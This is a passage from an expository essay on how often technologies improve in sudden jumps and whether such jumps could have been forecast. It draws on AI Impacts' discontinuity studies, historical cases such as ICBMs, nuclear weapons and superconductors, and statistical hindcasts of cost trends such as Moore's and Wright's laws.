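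Sempere also studied the record time for travelling around the world, where the scale makes a similar difference. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of the trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. The switch to liners and trains in 1870 was 740 years ahead on one scale and 1,986 on the other. Extrapolating travel time in a straight line eventually gives negative times, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithm but doesn't prove it right.

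### Jumps and changes of rate

A *change of rate* is a lasting shift in how fast a metric improves. It makes a forecast's error grow every year, whereas the error from a discontinuity stays constant if growth returns to its old rate. Suppose the metric that jumped from 600 to 800 goes back to growing by 2 units a year. A forecaster who had expected 610 is 190 units too low, and will still be 190 too low thirty years later. If growth had instead risen from 2 to 20 units a year without any jump, the forecast would be 18 units too low after one year and 540 too low after thirty.

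The Great Eastern was a jump in ship size, but no one at the time could have seen a lasting change in the rate of progress, because its record stood for decades. Land speed records changed rate without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, progress sped up from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and progress also sped up afterward, with the record temperature for superconductors rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

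Grace counted sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this relationship as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, more fast progress may follow a discontinuity.

Part of the overlap comes from the method. AI Impacts keeps using the old trend until there have been two fast values in a row, and starts a new trend at the third. If a metric grows by 2 units a year for a century and then by 50 a year, the first yearly value after the change counts as a discontinuity of 24 years and the next as one of about 19, even though the metric never jumped. Someone who has just seen a value arrive decades early therefore can't tell whether the metric jumped or began growing faster, and should allow for both.

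Fast progress can also stop. Five pyramids, starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, successively raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Where the jumps were

Discontinuities were far more common in *product features* than in other metrics. AI Impacts uses this term for a desirable quality of a usable object that is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 product features in the investigation averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Six metrics that came closer to a product's main purpose had only two discontinuities between them, neither large.

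One possible reason is that people can push a single feature a long way at the expense of others. The Paris Gun, a German First World War weapon, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about 1 mile. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure that never filled its holds. Jumps like these may depend more on whether someone will fund them than on new engineering knowledge.

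Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them directly. The pattern might also come partly from how cases were selected, since an unusually tall building is easier to notice and measure than a sudden improvement in overall value for money.

Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to have any. This suggests some of the 88 discontinuities reflect a badly fitting curve more than an abrupt event.

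The only two AI trends in the investigation had no discontinuity of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so regular that a jump equal to four years of progress stands out in 2008. Part of that jump was an artefact of faster computers, which the list's organisers started using at about the time that Rybka 3, a much stronger program, took the lead.

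AlexNet, a neural network famous as a breakthrough in labelling images, mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this result only 3 years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by the error rate, 4 years by its logarithm, and 6 years by its reciprocal. The competition had existed for just two years, so the earlier trend could have had almost any shape.

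These two cases are weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly. Even if half of all AI trends had a discontinuity, there would be a 25% chance that two trends picked at random both lacked one.

### Criticism and an independent count

A commenter on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) objected that anyone with enough archives and hindsight can find some metric that rose smoothly, whatever happened. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the large groups it affected, and doubted that progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

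In AI Impacts' cases, the size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, but the researchers found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Other commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about OpenAI's GPT-3 for a similar reason. It had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest language model of four months earlier, but its error in predicting text seemed to follow the existing trend.

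AI Impacts tried to limit this freedom by excluding metrics constructed to contain a jump and metrics nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Grace also prefers to count events rather than metrics, because people can define any number of similar metrics. These precautions don't address smooth curves that people find only after a jump. The jump was forecastable from such a curve only if a forecaster at the time had a reason to watch it.

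Poor early data can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects that it lacks records of the steps in between. Judging robustness is meant to remove such cases, and it leaves only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities. But the result then depends on one researcher's judgement. Grace would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

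Sempere thinks the robustness requirement excludes too much, and gives as an example the fall in book prices after the printing press was invented. Grace agrees that prices seem to have dropped sharply, but they had dropped about as much not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. The record is short and uncertain, so the later fall isn't clearly unusual. Grace's rule makes sense for judging extrapolation, since a trend that unclear would not have supported a confident forecast anyway. But it probably undercounts abrupt changes in technology.

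Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. Relying mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 19 were "big", which is 24% of the full sample. Sempere guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and rounded this to 10%.

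This sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much less rigorous. For instance, the aviation entry in Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) records a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts, which had airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, found a single discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956. The two findings are compatible because Sempere counted the arrival of powered flight, while AI Impacts measured changes in airspeed after it.

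An AI Impacts researcher replied that even 4 in 50 might be too high, because entries such as "robotics" cover many separate technologies, and a broad field can easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then compared broad entries with narrow ones and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. The researcher also noted that AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere listed as plausibly having big discontinuities, and had found large, robust ones in three. That is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but seven cases are too few to confirm it.

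Sempere's yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. That period includes millennia with almost no jumps. If printing is excluded and the count starts in 1750 or when the technology began, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year. The 1% rate applies only to technologies that have a jump at some point. Multiplying it by the 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump gives about 0.1% a year, the same as Grace's average.

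Sempere modeled the guess of a third on AI Impacts' 32%, so the agreement between them is less impressive than it looks. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point and, if there is one, perhaps a 2% chance each year that it occurs. Sempere admitted that this adjustment followed no principled method and might change substantially with more thought.

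## Whether past jumps could have been seen coming

A forecaster who knows only how often large jumps have happened in the past would give any one trend about a 0.1% chance of one each year. In the years before several of the ten events on Grace's list of large, robust discontinuities, people had much better evidence than this frequency, and some wrote down what they expected.

### Missiles

The data behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* include a 1945 Atlantic crossing by a Lockheed Constellation airliner at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, raised the speed to about 10,000 knots with its first successful test flight in August 1957. The earlier speeds of ships and aircraft gave no indication of such an increase.

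The physics of rockets did. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance

*R* = *v*² / *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is *v*/√2, so to cover the distance *R* it needs a horizontal speed of

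*u* = √(*gR*/2)

The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 km. To cover that distance, a ballistic missile would need a horizontal speed of roughly 7,000 knots on a flat Earth, or a little over 6,000 once the Earth's curvature is included. At the horizontal speed of the Constellation airliner, it would land after 4.5 km. AI Impacts calculates that the first ICBM would have been less than a hundred years ahead of the trend only if it had flown slower than 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow comes down within 300 km. The first ballistic missile to cross the ocean therefore had to beat the speed record by a huge margin, unless aircraft had become nearly as fast by then.

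Grace concludes that someone watching rockets improve faster than aircraft could plausibly have predicted the jump. Experts were following rockets at the time, but they disagreed about their prospects. In August 1945 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán told the US Army Air Forces that unmanned devices would carry weapons several thousand miles. That December, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket or would know for a very long time.

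Ten years later, the CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) estimated that the Soviet Union could already have a missile with a range of 650 km, and could have one with a range of about 1,600 km by 1955–1956, 3,000 km by 1958–1959 and 10,200 km by 1960–1961. These ranges imply average ground speeds of about 3,400, 5,100, 6,500 and 10,100 knots respectively. Even the shortest-range missile was more than ten times as fast as the Constellation, but its speed didn't count towards the record because it could not reach the other side.

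Five months before the R-7's test flight, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957) kept to the estimate that a Soviet military unit could have an ICBM in 1960–1961. Missiles normally reach military units some years after the first test, and the R-7 entered service in January 1960, at the early end of the range. The analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of a Soviet ICBM programme. They reasoned from what the Soviet armed forces would want, what Soviet engineers could build and what the economy could afford.

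In the same document they judged that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit in 1957. Sputnik went up that October and shocked the American public, but the White House had expected it, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. The article appeared in the journal of the CIA, which has an interest in defending its record, but the estimates are dated and anyone can check them. The public had some warning too, because the Soviet Union had announced in 1955 that it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–1958.

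Ryan and Keeley distinguish knowing that an adversary plans something from knowing its schedule. For example, in December 1955 analysts expected the Soviet Union to launch a simple satellite by 1958. A month later, CIA scientists thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if the Soviet Union spared no expense. Both groups were right that a satellite was coming, but their dates differed by more than a year.

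These forecasts are less impressive than they look because most of them concern what the Soviet Union *could* do by a certain year, so a later arrival would not have proved them wrong. They were also hard to check. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957) found the 1954 and 1955 missile estimates basically sound on Soviet capability and the general trend, but the reviewers had too little firm evidence to be sure. They pointed out that agreement between an old estimate and a new one does not show that the old one was right. They also found that the analysts had misjudged Soviet intentions by expecting designers to seek the longest range they could get from one class of missile.

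### The first flight across the Atlantic

Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew it non-stop at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for the previous sixteen years. Grace points out that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have crossed at its top speed of about 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and the crossing required about 1,600 miles, so aircraft were already far faster than ships by the time any of them had the range.

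Smooth progress can produce a jump like this. Suppose an ocean is 3,200 km wide. Ships cross it at 25 knots in year 0 and get 1% faster every year. Aircraft start at 30 knots and get 8% faster every year. Their range is only 50 km at first, but it doubles every three years.

| Year | Aircraft range (km) | Aircraft speed (knots) | Ship speed (knots) | Fastest crossing (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
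| 0 | 50 | 30 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 200 | 48 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 12 | 800 | 76 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| 17 | 2,540 | 111 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 18 | 3,200 | 120 | 29.9 | 120 |

In year 18 the record rises by 90 knots, which is about 140 years of progress at the old rate. In year 12, someone who knew only the record would forecast 29.9 knots for year 18. Someone who also followed aircraft would notice that aircraft range had to double only twice more, and would forecast both the year and the speed correctly.

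A forecaster who is unsure how quickly the range will grow can still know the size of a threshold jump fairly well, even if its date is uncertain by several years. If the range doubled every two and a half years from year 12, aircraft would first cross in year 17, and the jump would be worth 133 years. If it doubled every four years, they would first cross in year 20, and the jump would be worth 153 years.

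In 1919 there were also public signs of when the crossing would happen. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize before the war, and after it several crews prepared to compete. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown took off, another crew crossed in stages, covering more than half the ocean in one flight of about 15 hours. By then the open questions were which crew would succeed and in which month.

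### The transatlantic telegraph

Telegraphs had worked on land since the 1840s and under the English Channel since 1851, but a message to America still took more than a week by ship. Anyone could see years in advance that a working Atlantic cable would deliver short messages many times faster. The project was also public from the start, because its backers had to sell shares. The first link in the route between Europe and America was a cable laid across Canada's Cabot Strait in the summer of 1856 (Widdicombe, 2025).

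Nobody knew whether a given attempt to lay a transatlantic cable would work. Expeditions tried once in 1857, twice in 1858, once in 1865 and once in 1866. The second attempt of 1858 succeeded, but the cable failed within weeks. Its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply to Queen Victoria took 10 hours. One engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation (Conversable Economist, *When Information Flows Became Fast*, 2018). The 1866 cable lasted, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts it as a second jump.

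A forecaster could have estimated a chance per attempt. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

Chance of success = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

after *s* successes in *n* attempts. That makes the chance 1 in 4 before the attempt that worked in 1858, and 1 in 3 before the one in 1866. A careful forecaster would have gone higher in 1866, because the previous year's cable had snapped only after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it.

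To predict a date from the chance of success per attempt, one also has to know when the attempts will take place, and that depended on money. After the first cable failed, the public lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind all five attempts, could not raise enough capital again until 1864. Grace suspects that Field's persistence alone may have brought the telegraph forward by years. Forecasters could not have learned about his funding or persistence from trends in message speeds, though an investor who knew him might have known something about them.

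### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Evidence that such weapons were possible accumulated over twelve years, and the people with access to it changed during that time.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each reaction could set off two more. Eighty doublings would be enough to split about a kilogram of uranium. Szilard filed a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But when he filed it, he did not know of any element that did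 this. A well-informed forecaster at that point might have given an atomic bomb a small probability, but would have had little reason to favour any date.

The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and calculated how much energy it released. In the spring of 1939 a group in Paris published evidence that each split releases more than one neutron. These results appeared in ordinary scientific journals, which carried nearly a hundred papers on fission within a year.

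These papers were enough to estimate the size of the jump. A kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT if every nucleus splits. Suppose only 1% of the nuclei split, and the finished weapon weighs a hundred times as much as its uranium. The weapon would still release 2,000 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT.

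It was much less clear whether anyone could build such a weapon, because uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible but too heavy for an aircraft. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of pure uranium-235, and that a five-kilogram bomb would match several thousand tons of dynamite. The true minimum for a bare sphere is about 50 kg, so their estimate was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon.

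Frisch and Peierls sent their memorandum to the British government in secret, and American physicists began to withhold their own results the same year. From then on, only a small group had the evidence about when a bomb might arrive, though outsiders could still infer a little. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from British and American journals, and concluded that both countries were working on a bomb. In March 1944 an American science fiction magazine published a story about a uranium-235 bomb, written from public sources, and security officers questioned the editor. American spending on the project, which Grace puts at $23 billion in 2018 dollars, was probably the best single clue that the bomb would come within years rather than decades, but hardly anyone outside the project knew how large it was.

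### Superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose from 4.2 K (4.2 degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to about 23 K in 1973, then stayed there for more than a decade. The accepted theory, from 1957, explained superconductivity through vibrations in the material's crystal lattice, and physicists thought it ruled out anything much above 30 K. Both the trend and the theory suggested that a jump was unlikely.

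In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found superconductivity at around 30 K in a copper-oxide ceramic. They had concentrated on oxides since 1983, while most of the field worked on metal alloys. They had some reason to, because chemists already knew of an oxide that superconducted at 13 K. The theoretical limit on superconducting temperatures also applied only to the mechanism in the theory, and a few physicists had proposed others. A forecaster who knew all this in 1985 could have defended a low probability of a breakthrough but would have struggled to defend a high one.

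Their result was surprising mainly because of the material, since the temperature at which it superconducted was not clearly outside the old trend. The jump on Grace's list came early in 1987, when YBa2Cu3O7, a related compound, superconducted at over 90 K. By then, physicists had known for several months about a new family of materials with many untested members, and had found that squeezing the first one let it superconduct at higher temperatures. A forecaster in December 1986 had good reason to expect higher records soon, though not one three times as high within a few months.

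### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people building a technology often misjudge how close they are to success. MIRI, the research institute where he works, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but in five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish in a group. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects no similar signal for artificial general intelligence,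 because experts will always be able to dispute what an advance means.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people who say "fifty years" mostly mean that they can't see how to do it with what they have and know now, which feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else has even less to go on. On this view, good forecasters would have said all along, "Could be tomorrow, could be decades."

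This claim is weaker than it may sound, because Yudkowsky allows that people can sometimes make confident forecasts one or two years ahead, and that Fermi knew what was coming three months before the reactor ran. In effect, he holds that people can at best forecast how often such inventions arrive, except for insiders when an invention is nearly finished.

The two anecdotes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Wright told his story for its irony, in a 1908 speech, and the remark dates from a discouraging summer of glider tests. Within months the brothers had built a wind tunnel and had much better data on wings. Fermi gave the chain reaction a 10% chance before experiments showed how many neutrons fission releases, and a single miss can't show that 10% was unreasonable. Szilard had the same evidence and took the possibility far more seriously, which suggests that a better forecast was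 available. He later said that both men had wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down while he thought it meant preparing for it.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and should still expect 20 just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if an invention has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will say "about twenty years" every year until it arrives. So experts who still say "decades" shortly before a breakthrough haven't necessarily forecast badly. Even a forecast of "about fifty years", if it means a 2% chance each year, leaves a 4% chance that the invention arrives within two years.

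Another objection is that Yudkowsky's cases are all inventions that eventually arrived. In a 2017 MetaFilter thread also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader asked whether AI had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by noting that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away. Only forecasts collected at randomly chosen dates could settle whether experts tend to predict inventions too late or too early.

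The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that certain milestones would act as canaries, giving warning before AGI arrives. One objection in *New article from Oren Etzioni* is that this helps only if the milestones come well before AGI. In the historical cases, the interval varied widely. The bomb came over six years after the discovery of fission, but the jump in superconducting temperatures came only months after the first copper-oxide superconductor.

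Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One said that scores on Winograd schemas, a test of common-sense reading, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. This forecast seems to have held, since OpenAI's GPT-2 set a record of only about 71% in February 2019. It fits Yudkowsky's view that two years is roughly the limit for such forecasts. The CIA's ICBM estimate doesn't, because outsiders made it more than four years ahead and came close. But those analysts were predicting when the next step would come in a series of larger rockets whose physics they understood, which is easier than the problem facing AI researchers who don't know which ideas they are missing.

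### Jumps that did not arrive

Some forecasts that looked much like the successful ones failed. In 1946, the think tank RAND projected that the United States could launch a satellite in 1951. RAND was probably too optimistic about funding more than about physics, since the government did not start to consider the idea seriously until 1950.

The analysts who did well on Soviet missile technology were poor at estimating how many weapons there were or would be. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air display at which apparently the same ten heavy bombers flew past in different formations. Observers counted at least twenty and concluded that there might be up to forty. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the US State Department, set out several possible Soviet ICBM programmes, two of which would have produced enough missiles by early 1961 to threaten American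 bomber bases. Army and Navy intelligence thought a smaller programme more likely, and they were closer. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, shows that the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers.

Forecasts of fusion power have been premature since the 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within twenty years. In January 1958 British physicists announced that their ZETA machine was producing neutrons, and John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion. Within months the team found that they did not. In 2025 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid.

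Fusion also shows how forecasts based on a threshold can fail. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the standard measure of how close a fusion plasma is to producing net energy doubled roughly every two years. Someone who extrapolated that trend, as with the range of the aircraft in the example, would have expected useful power early in this century. Instead, progress stalled for about two decades, partly because the next step needed a much larger and more expensive machine.

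In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and temperatures of up to about 400 K, when the record at ordinary pressure was around 133 K. For a few days the evidence resembled that of early 1987, when laboratories also rushed to repeat a report of a ceramic that superconducted at a surprisingly high temperature. Laboratories reproduced the 1987 result within weeks, but they failed to reproduce the LK-99 result and traced the material's sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. A forecaster could not have dismissed either claim at once, but could have moved quickly towards the right answer as other laboratories reported their results.

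Nobody has a complete list of such warnings, so we can't calculate how often they come true. None of the five jumps was unforecastable in principle, though superconductivity comes closest.

| Jump | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First ICBM, 1957 | Unforecastable from its own trend | Crossing speeds gave no sign of it, but the growing range of rockets did |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Unforecastable from its own trend | Aircraft speed did not affect the record until range sufficed; the prize and earlier flights indicated the date |
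| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 and 1866 | Unforecastable from its own trend; forecastable as a rate | The gain was obvious in advance, but each attempt could fail and the dates depended on funding |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Unforecastable from its own trend; poorly forecast by those who dismissed them in 1939 | Published physics supported a better forecast, as Szilard, Frisch and Peierls showed |
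| High-temperature superconductors, 1986–1987 | Unforecastable from its own trend; at best forecastable as a rate before 1986 | Accepted theory pointed the other way until the first ceramic gave a few months' warning |

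## How well trend extrapolation predicts technology

All five of those jumps broke sharply with their trends, but they came from a list of jumps, so they cannot show how often extrapolation fails. To measure that, researchers have to apply one forecasting rule to many technologies at many dates, including the uneventful ones. Most such tests use costs, because yearly cost figures exist for many products.

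### A random walk with drift

According to the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage every year, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Real costs stray from the line, and a forecaster has to decide what to expect after a bad year. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line expects the cost to return to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume that it doesn't. In their model, a *random walk with drift*, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

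log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + *μ* + noise

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The noise has a standard deviation of *K*, and its effects are permanent.

To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then continue at that pace from the latest cost. The forecast can miss because future years bring new noise. If the yearly shocks are independent, their variances add up, and after *τ* years they come to *K*²*τ*. The forecast can also miss because the estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to *τ* and its variance in proportion to *τ*². Together,

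Expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The drift error becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

The transistor data cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and noise of 0.24 in the natural log of cost. Over ten years the drift adds up to −5, so the forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost (*e*⁵ ≈ 148). If the shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or about 0.86. That is a factor of about 2.35 either way, so one standard deviation covers falls from 63-fold to 350-fold.

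| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | One standard deviation, from 37 past changes | One standard deviation, from 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 148-fold | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 3.7 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 3.8 | Factor of 11 |

The forecast error grows with the horizon, but at first it grows more slowly than the progress. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the error in a forecast based on 37 past changes is about half the expected progress at one year and a sixth at ten years. A forecaster therefore has a fair idea of how far the cost will fall in a decade, but can't tell whether it will fall unusually fast next year.

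Under the same model, the jumps that AI Impacts counted should almost never happen. To be ten years ahead of this trend after one year, the cost of a transistor would have to fall 245-fold in that year, which is about 20 standard deviations from the forecast. How reassuring this is depends on whether the model describes real technologies.

### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation with hindcasts on 53 technologies, mostly chemicals but also memory chips, solar panels and beer. For every year that had at least five yearly changes before it, they used only the latest five to forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they mainly used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

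The formula gives the expected size of each error. Dividing each error by its expected size puts them all on the same scale, so errors for beer and memory chips can be pooled. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a *Student's t* distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution. The tails are thicker because five changes give only a rough estimate of the noise.

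The squared errors did grow with the horizon as predicted, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To explain the difference, Farmer and Lafond assumed that shocks are *autocorrelated*, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 for every technology, the errors fitted the predicted distribution well enough to pass their statistical tests. But they had chosen 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors. The average they estimated from the individual series was only about 0.25, and the errors failed the tests with that value. Using 0.63 widens the ten-year range for transistors from 63–350 to about 47–470.

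A forecast about the real future is a stricter test. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, and the model's median for 2023 was about $0.30, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.15 to $0.62. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. They report that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within this method's 95% ranges. The large economic models used in climate policy forecast solar costs poorly, putting them much too high when a simple extrapolation of published prices did better.

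The choice of technologies makes extrapolation look better in the hindcasts than it would in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, the last of which rose in cost by about 14% a year. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known how it would end. Even among the remaining 53, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

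Jumps should show up in these tests as *heavy tails*, meaning extreme errors are much more common than the model predicts. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails. In their simulations, heavy-tailed noise mainly increased errors at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at long horizons too. Several of the series do contain breaks in trend, but these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts overall.

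One of the 53 series, the cost of sequencing a human genome, nevertheless contains a large jump. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to $340,000 a year later, after laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. It had been falling by about a third a year, so the drop put it about six years ahead of its trend. A forecast based on the previous five changes would have missed by about 12 estimated standard deviations.

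The pooled test can still pass with an error like that. Five years of small changes can make a technology look much steadier than it is, and Student's distribution accounts for this. With five changes, the chance of an error of at least 12 estimated standard deviations is about 3 in 10,000 under that distribution, so we would expect two or three such errors among 8,212 forecasts. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about the size of ordinary errors but much weaker evidence that jumps are rare.

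### Time or production

Moore's law relates progress to time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright related it to production instead, finding that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. If this relationship, now called Wright's law, is the better guide, forecasters should track production as well as prices.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law, which uses each year's production rather than the running total, did worse at short horizons. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but it forecast so poorly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. With an extra number to adjust, the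 law could match accidents in past data that did not recur, a problem called *overfitting*.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially too. Suppose cost falls at a rate *a* and cumulative production grows at a rate *r*:

Cost ∝ *e*^(−*at*) and production ∝ *e*^(*rt*), so cost ∝ production^(−*a*/*r*)

The last expression is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports *a* = 0.121 and *r* = 0.318 for solar modules, which gives an exponent of −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23%, and at growth rate *r* production doubles every 2.2 years. If a forecaster assumes production will keep growing at this rate, both laws give the same cost forecast.

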